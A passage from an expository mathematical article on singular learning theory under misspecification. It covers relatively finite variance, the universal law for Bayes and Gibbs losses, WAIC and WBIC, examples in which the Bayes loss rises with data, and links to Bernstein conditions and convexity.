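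The two versions average f² under different distributions. The noise in the standard form comes from data drawn from q, so the average under q is the relevant one. If q(x)/p0(x) stays between two positive constants, the two averages differ by at most a constant factor, and the two conditions are equivalent near p0. The ratio always has such bounds when there are finitely many outcomes and both q and p0 give each one positive probability.

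A bounded ratio q(x)/p0(x) is sufficient but not necessary. For the normal model with data of variance 4, the ratio grows without limit in the tails. Yet f = w²/2 − xw has mean square w² + w⁴/4 under p0 and 4w² + w⁴/4 under q, and both are at most a constant times K = w²/2 when w is bounded.

A model can have relatively finite variance without being renormalisable if it gives probability to outcomes that never occur. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, but only the first two occur, each half the time. The model gives each of these two a probability of ¼ − w⁴, and gives the other two ¼ + w + w⁴ and ¼ − w + w⁴. Near w = 0, K is about 4w⁴. The average of f² is about 16w⁸ under q but about 8w² under p0, so the variance is relatively finite although the model is not renormalisable. The free energy formula still holds, with λ = 1/4, because the observed outcomes produce no noise. *From Global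 to Local* (2025) rules out such cases by requiring every distribution in the model to have the same support as q.

Relatively finite variance also implies that the best distribution is unique. As Troiani and Murfet point out, if w is optimal then K(w) = 0, so the average of f² is zero, and p(x|w) must agree with p0 on everything that q can produce. Renormalisability restricts only distributions close to p0, so Watanabe's 2010 paper assumes uniqueness separately. If several distributions are equally good, the free energy contains a further term, according to *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020).

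### When the condition holds

Both versions hold in every realisable case, by the argument above, and also in every regular case. In a regular model, K grows at least quadratically with the distance from w0. Since f is zero at w0 and analytic in w, it grows at most linearly with that distance, so the average of f² grows at most quadratically. The ratio of that average to K therefore stays bounded, whether or not the model contains the truth.

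The same reasoning applies to models that are singular only because some of their parameters are redundant. If all optimal parameters give the same distribution and K grows quadratically with the distance from the optimal set, the variance is relatively finite.

These arguments do not cover the hidden unit with target x², because K is of fourth order at the crossing point. The bound still holds there because f is of second order, and a direct calculation with |v| ≤ 1 shows that the average of f² is at most 4.5K. The bound fails if K vanishes too fast relative to f, as in an example in Watanabe's 2010 paper where K is of fourth order in the parameter and f is only of first order.

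A similar condition appears in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to this setting, but has to assume an analogue of relatively finite variance at a local minimum that is not global.

### The universal law for losses

The standard form also gives the expected losses. For a parameter drawn from the posterior, nK(w) is t, so the Gibbs loss exceeds L0 by the average of t divided by n. At a fixed u, the posterior density of t is proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t·ξ(u)). Integrating by parts gives

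⟨t⟩ = λ + ½⟨√t ξ(u)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote posterior averages. The *singular fluctuation* ν is half the expected value of ⟨√t ξ(u)⟩ over samples. The Gibbs loss therefore exceeds L0 by (λ + ν)/n. On the training data the excess is t − √t·ξ instead of t, which changes the result to (λ − ν)/n.

Predicting with the posterior mixture lowers each loss by about half the posterior variance of log p(x|w). Watanabe shows that this variance, summed over the n observations, has an expected value that approaches 2ν. Each Bayes loss is therefore lower than the corresponding Gibbs loss by ν/n:

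| Expected loss | On new data | On the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | L0 + (λ + ν)/n | L0 + (λ − ν)/n |
| Bayes | L0 + λ/n | L0 + (λ − 2ν)/n |

Watanabe calls these formulas, which omit terms smaller than 1/n, the universal law. The 2010 paper proves the law for every renormalisable case, including unrealisable and singular ones.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. J is the Hessian of L at w0. I is the average under q of the matrix ∇log p(x|w0) ∇log p(x|w0)ᵀ, and it measures how much the gradient of the loss varies across observations. If the distribution is realisable, I = J and ν = d/2. Otherwise, ν can be larger or smaller than d/2.

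For the normal model with data of variance 4, the gradient at w0 = 0 is x, so I = 4 and J = 1, which gives λ = 1/2 and ν = 2. With 100 observations, the Bayes loss exceeds L0 by 0.005 and the Gibbs loss exceeds it by 0.025. If the data had variance 1, matching the model, the excesses would be 0.005 and 0.010. The wrong variance therefore leaves the finite-data excess of the Bayes mixture unchanged but multiplies that of a single posterior draw by 2.5.

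In singular models, ν has no comparably simple formula. Watanabe wrote in 2010 that λ had been calculated for several singular models in the realisable case, but that ν was unknown. We can still estimate ν from the data as half the total posterior variance.

### WAIC and its errors

In practice, people want to estimate the loss on new data from the training data alone. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) takes the training loss of the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter that fits the sample best, and adds d/n. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) starts from the Bayes training loss:

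WAIC = Bayes training loss + (1/n) Σ (posterior variance of log p(X_i|w)).

By the universal law, the Bayes loss on new data exceeds the training loss by 2ν/n on average. The variance term that WAIC adds to the training loss also has an expected value of about 2ν/n. The expected value of WAIC therefore matches the expected Bayes loss to order 1/n, and WAIC can be calculated without knowing λ, L0 or the true distribution.

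AIC has the right expected value when the model is regular and the true distribution is realisable. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, notes that in the regular unrealisable case tr(IJ⁻¹) must replace d, giving the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC). For the normal model with data of variance 4, the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected loss of L0 + 2/n. TIC has the same expected value, while the expected value of AIC is L0 − 1/n. In a singular model with a single optimal point, J has no inverse, so TIC is undefined.

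In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), Watanabe tested WAIC and AIC on a singular but realisable problem. The data were 200 noisy copies of an 8 × 8 matrix of rank 2, and the model was a product of two matrices with rank at most 6. Over 200 trials, the Bayes loss exceeded the entropy by 0.117 on average. The WAIC estimate of this excess was 0.118, and the AIC estimate was 0.150.

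Unbiasedness does not make WAIC accurate on a single sample. Watanabe proves that

(Bayes loss − L0) + (WAIC − L_n(w0)) = 2λ/n + smaller terms.

When a sample's true excess is larger than average, WAIC's estimate of it is smaller than average by the same amount. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, has the same defect.

Watanabe says that no intuitive explanation is known in general, but in the normal model the cause is easy to see. The posterior is centred near the sample mean. If the sample mean is far from zero by chance, predictions of new data are worse by half its square. But the posterior also fits the sample better than w0 does by the same amount, which lowers WAIC.

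Watanabe's remedy is to calculate leave-one-out cross-validation on one part of the sample, test the resulting predictions on the rest, and average the two losses. In the matrix experiment, this reduced the typical error of the estimated excess from 0.049 to 0.039. Watanabe proves that an equal split halves the variance of the estimated excess for regular models, but whether the same holds for singular models is an open question.

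Misspecification can also make it harder to compare models by WAIC. WAIC contains L_n(w0), which differs from L0 by a random amount of order 1/√n. This amount is the same for any two models that contain the truth, so it cancels when we compare them, but it generally does not cancel if the models are misspecified in different ways. The remaining difference can be much larger than the 1/n terms that WAIC is designed to estimate.

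### WBIC

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy instead of the loss on new data. It is the average of nL_n(w) over a *tempered* posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power β = 1/log n. For 10,000 observations, β is about 0.11, so this posterior is much more spread out than the ordinary one.

To see why this power works, let F(β) be minus the log of the integral of the tempered likelihood over the prior. F(0) is zero, F(1) is the free energy F_n, and the derivative of F is the tempered average of nL_n(w). By the mean value theorem, this average equals F_n at some β between 0 and 1, and Watanabe (2012) proves that this β is unique. For small β, the standard form implies that the average of nK_n(w) is about λ/β, which matches the λ log n term in the free energy when β = 1/log n.

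The paper proves that under relatively finite variance, whether or not the distribution is realisable,

WBIC = nL_n(w0) + λ log n + U_n √(½ λ log n) + O(1).

Here U_n is a random variable with mean zero that becomes Gaussian as n grows. It vanishes in models where positive and negative values of u^k balance, as they do for the hidden unit. In the realisable case its variance is below 1, but the proof of this bound uses the value 2 for the average of a², so it does not apply to unrealisable distributions.

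Watanabe tried the method on models that predict six outputs from six inputs through a matrix of rank at most H. The true rank was 3, so the models with H = 1 and H = 2 were misspecified. Each of the 100 samples had 500 observations, and Watanabe estimated λ by comparing tempered averages at two values of β.

| H | Contains the truth | λ in theory | Mean estimate of λ | Mean WBIC relative to H = 3 |
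|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5.5 | 5.50 | +17,829 |
| 2 | No | 10 | 9.93 | +3,018 |
| 3 | Yes | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 15 | 14.69 | +6.8 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15.74 | +12.2 |
| 6 | Yes | 17 | 16.53 | +16.6 |

WBIC was lowest for H = 3 in all 100 samples. Choosing H = 2 would lower the complexity term by about 22 (3.5 log 500), but the misfit would raise WBIC by far more. The estimates of λ were at least as accurate for the two misspecified models as for the others. However, this is an easy kind of misspecification. In both of these models, λ is half the number of parameters left after removing redundant ones. One would expect this if K grows quadratically away from the optimal set, and in that case the variance is relatively finite. The experiment therefore does not show how WBIC behaves when the variance is not relatively finite.

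## Two ways the condition fails, and how learning curves change

Relatively finite variance fails if a small change in the parameter alters the distribution much more than it alters the loss. It also fails if several different distributions share the lowest loss. In the known examples of both failures, the expected Bayes loss falls below L0, the lowest loss of any single parameter. It then rises back towards L0 as data accumulate, so the predictions get worse on average.

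### A model that curves around the truth

Watanabe's 2010 paper works through an example with a single best distribution. The observations are points (x, y) in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution with mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each direction. The model's distributions have the same shape, but their means must lie on the curve

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)),

where a is the only parameter.

For normal distributions with these variances, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means. The squared distance from the true mean to the model's mean is a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1) = a⁴ + 1. The best parameter is therefore a = 0, which puts the model's mean at (0, 1). The gap L0 − S is ½, and the excess loss is K(a) = a⁴/2.

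Moving a away from zero shifts the mean sideways by a, so the divergence from the best distribution p0 is about a²/2. K is much smaller because the curve near (0, 1) almost coincides with the unit circle around the true mean, so moving along it barely changes the distance to the true mean.

The log density ratio is

f = a⁴/2 − ax − (√(a⁴ − a² + 1) − 1)·y.

Its mean square is about a² for small a. The ratio of this to K is about 2/a², which is 200 at a = 0.1 and grows without limit as a approaches zero. Neither relatively finite variance nor renormalisability holds, even though the model has one parameter, one optimal point and no redundancy.

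### Where the noise puts the posterior

Let ξ be the sum of the x-coordinates of the data divided by √n, which is a standard normal variable. The coefficient of y in f is only of order a², so for large n the x term dominates the noise, and

nK_n(a) ≈ na⁴/2 − √n·a·ξ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2na³ = √n·ξ, so the posterior peaks near

a* = (ξ/2)^(1/3) · n^(−1/6).

The second derivative there is 6na*². The posterior's standard deviation is therefore 1/(√(6n)·|a*|), which is of order n^(−1/3) and much smaller than a* itself when n is large.

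With a million observations and ξ = 1, the posterior is centred at 0.079 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The parameters with K(a) ≤ 1/n, which determine the free energy in the ordinary theory, all lie within 0.038 of zero, so the posterior puts almost no mass on them. At the posterior's peak, nK adds about 20 to the total loss on the sample, but the noise term lowers it by 79.

The Gibbs loss exceeds L0 by about K(a*) = ½(ξ/2)^(4/3) · n^(−2/3). Since the average of |ξ|^(4/3) is 0.831, the expected excess is 0.165·n^(−2/3). The constant printed in Watanabe's paper gives 0.415 instead, which is too large by a factor of 2^(4/3), apparently because the calculation drops the 2 that divides ξ. This error doesn't change the powers of n or the signs.

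The free energy provides a check. At a*, nK_n equals −(3/2)na*⁴, which averages −0.495·n^(1/3), and the width of the posterior adds ⅓ log n. So

E[F_n] = nL0 − 0.495·n^(1/3) + ⅓ log n + O(1).

The expected Bayes loss is the increase in this quantity when one more observation arrives, which is L0 − 0.165·n^(−2/3) to leading order. With the constants corrected, Watanabe's four losses are:

| Expected loss | On new data | On the training data |
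|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | L0 + 0.165·n^(−2/3) | L0 − 0.495·n^(−2/3) |
| Bayes | L0 − 0.165·n^(−2/3) | L0 − 0.824·n^(−2/3) |

Since K is of fourth order, λ is ¼, and under the universal law the Bayes loss would be L0 + 0.25/n. After a million observations, the actual loss is below L0 by about 65 times 0.25/n.

On average, WAIC still matches the Bayes loss on new data. Its variance term averages 0.659·n^(−2/3), and adding this to the Bayes training loss gives L0 − 0.165·n^(−2/3). But the posterior variance summed over the observations grows like n^(1/3), instead of approaching 2ν as in the ordinary theory.

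### Why an average can beat every single parameter

The model's curve is an arc centred on the true mean. The mean of the posterior mixture is an average of points on this arc, so it lies slightly inside the arc, closer to the true mean.

The size of the shift follows from the fact that the squared distance from the origin to an average of points equals their average squared distance minus their variance. Averaging over the posterior therefore lowers the loss by about half the posterior variance of a, which averages 0.330·n^(−2/3), twice the Gibbs excess. The mixture is also a little wider than the true distribution, but the extra width increases the loss only by an amount proportional to the square of the posterior variance, which is negligible.

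For large n, the mixture predicts better than p0 on any sample where the posterior variance exceeds a*⁴. This happens when |ξ| is below 0.82, which is the case for about 59 per cent of samples. Raising the likelihood to a power β below 1 widens the posterior and increases the gain. In Watanabe's formula with the corrected constant, the Bayes loss is L0 + (0.165 − 0.330/β)·n^(−2/3), so the loss is below L0 for every β less than 2.

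None of this can happen in a realisable model, because L0 is then the entropy and no forecast has a lower expected loss. It also cannot happen if the model is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its distributions. The Bayes prediction then belongs to the model, so its loss is at least L0. Neural networks with Gaussian noise are not convex, since a mixture of two normal distributions with different means is not normal.

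### From one best distribution to two

Watanabe's example lies on a boundary. With a coefficient γ on the a² term, the model's mean is (a, √(a⁴ − γa² + 1)) and its squared distance from the truth is 1 + (1 − γ)a² + a⁴.

If γ is below 1, the loss rises quadratically from a = 0 and the model is regular. Its learning coefficient is ½ and its singular fluctuation is ν = 1/(2(1 − γ)), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If γ is between 1 and 2, the curve bends more sharply than the circle, and there are two best parameters, a = ±√((γ − 1)/2), which give mirror-image distributions.

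| γ | Best mean | Leading change in expected free energy | Bayes loss minus L0, leading term | The same at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 1) | +½ log n | +0.5/n | +0.00005 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | −0.495·n^(1/3) | −0.165·n^(−2/3) | −0.0004 |
| 1.5 | (±0.5, 0.83) | −0.40·√n | −0.20/√n | −0.0020 |

It would be a coincidence for γ to equal 1 exactly, but a value close to 1 can matter too. With γ = 0.99, the a⁴ term still contributes more than the a² term to the excess loss at the posterior's peak on most samples until n reaches about 50,000. It takes less of a coincidence for two distributions to be equally good, because a symmetry in the data that the model cannot reproduce is enough, as with the mirror symmetry here.

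Relatively finite variance must fail when there are two best distributions, at parameters w1 and w2. If p0 is the distribution at w1, then at w2 K is zero but the average of f² is positive.

Nagayasu and Watanabe worked out the consequences in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, and Nagayasu's doctoral thesis (2024), *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network*, gives a fuller account. Their theorem weakens the condition so that, for each parameter w, the bound on f² only has to hold relative to some best distribution instead of all of them. One can then divide the parameter set into regions, each containing one best distribution. The ordinary free energy formula holds inside each region, with the region's own best parameter w_i, learning coefficient λ_i and multiplicity m_i.

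The best parameters w_i all have the expected loss L0, but their losses on a finite sample differ. By the central limit theorem, nL_n(w_i) = nL0 − √n·G_i, where the G_i are approximately normal with mean zero. The region with the largest G_i fits the sample best, and for large n it almost always dominates the total free energy. Taking expectations gives

E[F_n] = nL0 − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1),

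where μ is the expected value of the largest G_i. The coefficients λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the regions' λ_i and m_i, weighted by each region's probability of fitting best.

μ is positive because the largest of several variables with mean zero has a positive mean unless they are all equal. For two distributions, the larger of G_1 and G_2 is G_2 plus the positive part of G_1 − G_2. If τ is the standard deviation of log p(X|w1)/p(X|w2), then μ = τ/√(2π).

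One more observation changes −μ√n by about −μ/(2√n). If the expected Bayes loss has an expansion in powers of n, as Nagayasu assumes, it must be

L0 − μ/(2√n) + smaller terms.

For γ = 1.5 the log ratio of the two best distributions is just x, so τ = 1 and μ = 0.40.

### The gain comes from near ties

On most samples one of the two distributions fits much better than the other. Let D be the log of the posterior odds between them. Apart from smaller terms, D is a sum of n independent contributions, each with mean zero and standard deviation τ. With τ = 1 and n = 10,000, D has a standard deviation of 100. It lies between −5 and 5 on only 4 per cent of samples, so the odds exceed about 150 to 1 on the other 96 per cent. On those samples the posterior puts almost all its weight on one distribution, and the Bayes loss is almost exactly L0.

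During a near tie, the prediction averages the two distributions, and the benefit per observation does not depend on n. For γ = 1.5, an even split lowers the loss by 0.113. The average gain shrinks as n grows only because near ties become rarer. The probability density of D near zero is 1/(τ√(2πn)), and integrating the benefit over all values of D gives τ²/2. Their product is τ/(2√(2πn)), which is the μ/(2√n) in the theorem.

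*Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) describes the same tendency in averaging over separate models. Except in a few special cases, the weights collapse onto one model as data accumulate, and misspecification makes them collapse too readily even when several models predict about equally well.

The collapse is not permanent if the distributions are exactly tied. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, a paper on how economic agents learn from data, proves that with finitely many tied distributions the posterior comes arbitrarily close to certainty about each of them infinitely often. D moves like a random walk with mean-zero steps, so it strays from zero by amounts of order √n, while a difference between learning coefficients contributes only a term of order log n. As Jin notes, learning coefficients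 therefore don't determine which of the best distributions the posterior favours, although they do determine which parameters it favours among those that give the same distribution.

Nagayasu leaves open how WAIC and WBIC behave in this situation. For WAIC, the near-tie calculation with two isolated optima extends to the training data. The Bayes training loss is L0 − 3μ/(2√n) on average, and the variance term adds μ/√n. WAIC therefore averages L0 − μ/(2√n), which matches the expected generalization loss. On a single sample, however, L_n(w0) differs randomly from L0 by an amount of the same order as the gain of μ/(2√n), so one could not recognise the gain from WAIC.

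### A sigmoid unit fitted to a plateau

Nagayasu and Watanabe's example is a network with one unit, whose output is 1/(1 + exp(−ax − b)). The symmetric target function rises linearly from 0 at x = −2 to 1 at x = −1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls linearly to 0 at x = 2. The inputs are uniformly distributed between −2 and 2.

A single sigmoid either rises everywhere or falls everywhere, so it can follow only one slope of the plateau. Two parameter pairs (a, b) are optimal. The first, (5.13, 7.71), gives a curve that follows the left slope and stays near 1 on the right, and the second, (−5.13, 7.71), gives its mirror image. Near each optimum the loss is shaped like a quadratic bowl in two dimensions, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

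In their simulation, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each of the two units has a gap L0 − S of about 1.05, nearly all from the slope it misses. An even mixture of the two has a gap below 0.36. On either slope, the mixture gives half its weight to the correct unit, which adds at most log 2 = 0.69 to the loss, and on the plateau the units agree.

Numerical integration gives μ ≈ 1.77 for this problem, so the theorem predicts

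E[F_n] = nL0 − 1.77√n + log n + O(1).

Apart from the bounded term, the expected free energy should be 13 below nL0 at n = 100 and 37 below it at n = 600. Under the ordinary formula, it would be 4.6 and 6.4 above nL0. Nagayasu and Watanabe computed the free energy by summing over a fixed grid of parameters, for sample sizes from 100 to 600 in steps of 100. They averaged over 10,000 samples at the smallest size and 60,000 at the largest. The simulated averages followed the predicted curve, and the remaining difference stayed about the same size, as expected for a bounded term.

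The thesis gives the prior for a as uniform from 0 to 20. This must be a misprint, probably for −20 to 20, because a prior from 0 to 20 would exclude the second optimum, and therefore the √n term that appeared in the simulation.

This experiment tests the free energy, from which the rise in the Bayes loss follows indirectly. For the same problem, the formula implies that the Bayes loss rises from about 0.08 below L0 after 100 observations to 0.03 below it after 600.

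A second experiment in the thesis measures the Bayes loss itself, but much less precisely. The data come from four normal distributions centred on the corners of a square, and the model is a mixture of only two. Rotating a best fit by a quarter turn gives another best fit. Over 100 repetitions at each sample size, the average loss rose by 0.018 between n = 100 and n = 500. The standard error of the difference is about 0.016, so the experiment is only weak evidence for the effect.

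Nagayasu suggests that a loss that grows with the sample size could be a sign that the model is too small, or that the data have a symmetry the model cannot express. Nagayasu also compares this growth to deep double descent, in which the test error of trained networks can increase as data are added. Whether the two phenomena are related is unknown.

### Infinitely many best distributions

Nagayasu's proof covers finitely many best distributions. If there are infinitely many, the G_i become a Gaussian process on the set of best distributions, and μ should become the expected maximum of that process. Such maxima rarely have exact formulas, but the thesis mentions two general tools, the tube method for approximating their distribution and chaining for bounding their mean.

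One case can be solved exactly. Keep the same truth in the plane, and let the model's mean lie anywhere on the unit circle around it, with a uniform prior. Every parameter is now optimal, so K is zero everywhere. The sample still favors the direction of its own mean. If R is the length of the sample mean multiplied by √n, and θ is the angle from that direction, then

F_n = nL_n − log(average over θ of exp(√n·R·cos θ)),

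where nL_n is the total loss on the sample averaged around the circle. The average value of R is √(π/2) = 1.25, and for large n

E[F_n] = nL0 − 1.25√n + ¼ log n + O(1).

The √n term has the form that the finite theorem would suggest. The logarithmic term comes from the width of the posterior, which covers an arc of length of order n^(−1/4) around the favored direction. It does not come from the volume of nearly optimal parameters, which never shrinks, so λ is 0. The Bayes loss is L0 − 0.63/√n to leading order, but the gain no longer depends on rare ties, because every sample leaves an arc of distributions that fit almost equally well, and averaging over the arc moves the prediction slightly inward.

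The learning curve in this example rises from the start. Before any data arrive, the prediction averages the model's distributions uniformly around the circle. This average has a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.5 for each single parameter, and by symmetry no other average has a smaller gap. Each new observation makes the posterior more concentrated on average and raises the expected loss, which goes from S + 0.08 towards S + 0.5.

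Having infinitely many best distributions can increase μ, but the free energy should still grow no faster than √n as a result. The free energy cannot be lower than the smallest total loss on the sample, and under the theory's usual conditions sampling noise lowers the total loss by at most order √n anywhere on a bounded parameter set. Nagayasu likewise expects √n to be the extreme case. A single best distribution gives smaller powers. When f is of first order, balancing nK against the noise as above gives n^(1/3) if K is of fourth order and n^(2/5) if K is of sixth order.

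### Why the posterior gives up a good average

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace the problem to the quantity that the posterior minimises. Among all probability distributions Q over parameters, the Bayes posterior is the one that minimises

(average over Q of L_n(w)) + D(Q‖prior)/n.

The first term is the average loss of the individual parameters, not the loss of their averaged prediction. The second term keeps Q spread out, but it shrinks as n grows. Q then concentrates on the parameters with the lowest individual losses, even if a mixture would predict better.

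In the circle example, every Q has the same average expected loss, L0, while the loss of the mixture ranges from L0 down to L0 − 0.42. The expected version of the first term is therefore the same for the best mixture and the worst, and once the second term becomes negligible, sampling noise determines which arc the posterior covers. In *Learning under Model Misspecification*, Masegosa (2019) also uses bounds on the loss of averaged predictions to conclude that Bayesian averaging is suboptimal for prediction when the model is misspecified.

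The opposite problem can occur on small samples, where the posterior may keep a mixture that predicts well even though its members are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen observed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), in a regression problem where the Bayes prediction had a lower log loss than the best parameter until n was about 100. They call the effect *hypercompression*, because a free energy far below the best parameter's total loss corresponds to a shorter code than the best parameter provides.

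If F_n falls far below nL_n(w0), that is evidence of misspecification, provided one can find w0 or a parameter nearly as good. Such a shortfall would be very unlikely in a realisable model. If p0 generates the data, the likelihood averaged over the prior, divided by the likelihood of w0, has expected value 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that F_n is at least k below nL_n(w0) is then at most e^(−k). For k = 13, the predicted average shortfall for the sigmoid unit at n = 100, the bound is about two in a million.

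A low log loss does not guarantee good predictions by other measures. In an experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen that *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews, a fair coin flip determines how each observation arises. On heads, the observation comes from a distribution in the model, and on tails, it sits at one fixed point with no noise. The model assumes the same noise everywhere. As data accumulate, the squared error of Bayesian regression rises to a broad peak before it falls again. The calculations involved no approximations, so Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the peak to Bayes' rule itself under this kind of misspecification. Non-convexity again makes this peak possible, but the damage can be much greater than in the examples above, where the loss only climbs back to that of the best parameter.

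## The same obstacle in the theory of fast and slow learning rates

Learning theorists derived the bound on the average of f² in a separate way. *Agnostic learning* does not assume that the model contains the true distribution. It compares a learner with the best member of its class, so the analysis involves only the excess loss K and not the gap L0 − S.

The standard learner in this theory is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the parameter with the lowest average loss on the sample. For log loss, this parameter is the maximum likelihood estimate. The learner is *proper*, meaning that it always returns a member of the class, whereas the Bayesian posterior mixture is improper because it usually lies outside the class.

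Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1974 that a classifier's excess error can fall like 1/n, where n is the number of observations, if some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the best guarantee that holds for every data source is of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, 10,000 observations then guarantee an excess of 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Researchers have since studied when the fast rate is possible without a perfect classifier, and *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) unifies most of the known answers under one condition.

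### The Bernstein condition

The *Bernstein condition* requires constants C and κ, with κ between 0 and 1, such that for every w

average under q of f(x,w)² ≤ C · K(w)^κ.

With κ = 1 this is relatively finite variance. With κ = 0 it holds for any bounded loss and so adds no information.

The exponent determines the learning rate. In outline, the argument follows a recipe that van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, sets out in three steps. First, if the learner picks w, then w fits the sample at least as well as w0, so sampling noise must have hidden the whole of its excess loss K(w). Second, the noise in the average of f over n observations is at most about √(C·K^κ/n). Third, K can therefore be no larger than about this amount, and solving for K gives

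K ≤ (C/n)^(1/(2−κ)), up to a constant factor.

The rate is 1/√n for κ = 0 and 1/n for κ = 1. A larger κ gives a faster rate because the noise then shrinks as the learner approaches w0. The full proof must control the noise at all parameters at once, which requires a measure of the size of the class. Intermediate exponents also occur in practice. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) derives them for classifiers that must do well on several groups of people or cases, using an assumption about how often the two labels are almost equally likely.

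The two failures of relatively finite variance correspond to smaller values of κ. On Watanabe's curve, K = a⁴/2 and the average of f² is about a². Since a² = √2·K^(1/2), κ = 1/2. If two distributions tie for best, K is zero at the second one while the average of f² is positive, so only κ = 0 is possible.

| | Largest κ | Bernstein rate | Gibbs loss minus L0 | Bayes loss minus L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
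| Relatively finite variance | 1 | 1/n | (λ + ν)/n | λ/n |
| Watanabe's curve | 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.165·n^(−2/3) | −0.165·n^(−2/3) |
| Two tied distributions | 0 | n^(−1/2) | of order 1/n | −μ/(2√n) |

The exponents in the last two rows come from arithmetic on the formulas for f and K, not from a published theorem. The same arithmetic works for flatter curves. For example, if K is of sixth order and f of first order, κ is 1/3 and the rate is n^(−3/5), which matches a free energy term of order n^(2/5).

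The powers of n agree, but they describe different quantities. The Bernstein rate is an upper bound on the excess loss of a single chosen parameter, and it has to hold with the same constants for every truth that satisfies the condition. The last two columns are averages for one particular truth. In the third row, the Bernstein rate is much slower than the rate of the Gibbs loss, and the Bayes loss has the opposite sign.

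### Ties are harmless, near ties are not

The slow rate comes from near ties. In an exact tie, a proper learner has zero excess loss whichever minimizer it picks.

Suppose a class contains only two distributions, the second has an expected loss Δ higher than the first, and the log ratio of the two is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. After 10,000 observations, the difference between their average losses on the sample has a standard deviation of 0.01. If Δ is 0.05, the learner almost never picks the wrong distribution. If Δ is 0.0075, it picks the wrong one 23 per cent of the time, for an expected excess loss of 0.0017. This is about the highest expected excess loss for any Δ, because a smaller Δ makes mistakes more common but each adds less loss, while a larger Δ makes them rarer.

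In general, the worst Δ is about 0.75/√n and gives an expected excess loss of about 0.17/√n, so the worst Δ shrinks as n grows. After a million observations it would be 0.00075, while at Δ = 0.0075 the learner would pick the wrong distribution less than once in ten trillion samples. No single true distribution in this example produces the 1/√n rate at every sample size.

*Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm* (Mendelson, 2008) proves a general version for learning functions without noise. The construction starts from a target with two best approximations in the class and moves it towards one of them by a fraction of order 1/√n. Under mild conditions, the excess loss of empirical risk minimisation is then at least of order 1/√n with probability at least 1/12. For any fixed position of the target, the rate is faster if the class is small enough.

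Targets at a positive distance from every tie satisfy the Bernstein condition. For squared loss, Mendelson gives κ = 1 with a constant proportional to ρ/(ρ − 1). Here ρ is a ratio of two distances measured from the best approximation along the straight line through the target. The numerator is the distance to the point beyond which targets have more than one best approximation, and the denominator is the distance to the target itself.

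This formula fits the curves with coefficient γ from the previous section. For γ below 1, the truth is at distance 1 from the best mean and the ties begin at distance 1/γ, so ρ = 1/γ and the constant is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The singular fluctuation ν also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 1, Watanabe's example, the truth lies exactly on the edge of the region of ties. The best approximation is still unique, but there is no margin, and κ drops to 1/2.

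### Why convex classes escape

For squared loss, a convex class of functions satisfies the condition with κ = 1 even if the target lies outside it. Let g0 be the best function in the class, r the target minus g0, and δ the difference between another member and g0. With Gaussian noise of variance 1,

K = ½·(average of δ²) − (average of rδ).

A convex class contains every function on the line segment between g0 and the other member. None of these functions fits better than g0, so a small step from g0 along the segment cannot reduce the loss. The average of rδ is therefore zero or negative, so K is at least half the average of δ².

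The log density ratio is f = δ²/2 − (r + noise)·δ. If |δ/2 − r| never exceeds M, the average of f² is at most (1 + M²) times the average of δ², and hence at most 2(1 + M²)·K. Misfit increases the constant through M but does not change the exponent. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) calculates that the average of f² is exactly K(2 + K) when r is zero and the outputs form a fixed vector.

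On Watanabe's curve the average of rδ is positive and cancels the leading part of ½δ², which leaves only the fourth-order remainder.

In *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998) expressed this contrast in terms of how many observations a learner needs. To bring the excess loss below ε with a convex class of limited richness, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a class whose closure is not convex, they claimed that a proper learner needs on the order of 1/ε² in the worst case. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 observations instead of 100.

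Their proof of the second claim contained an error. It relied on a bounded target with two best approximations, which might not exist for every non-convex class. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008), in *Correction to “The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss”*, keep the result for finite-dimensional classes and for classes that remain non-convex, even after taking the closure, when restricted to some finite set of inputs. The second group includes sums of a fixed number of linear threshold units, which are one-hidden-layer networks whose hidden units take only two values. *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*, an earlier paper that had pointed out a gap in the proof, also showed that non-convex classes allow fast rates for most targets, with bounds that depend on how far the target is from those with several best fits.

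### Networks of fixed width

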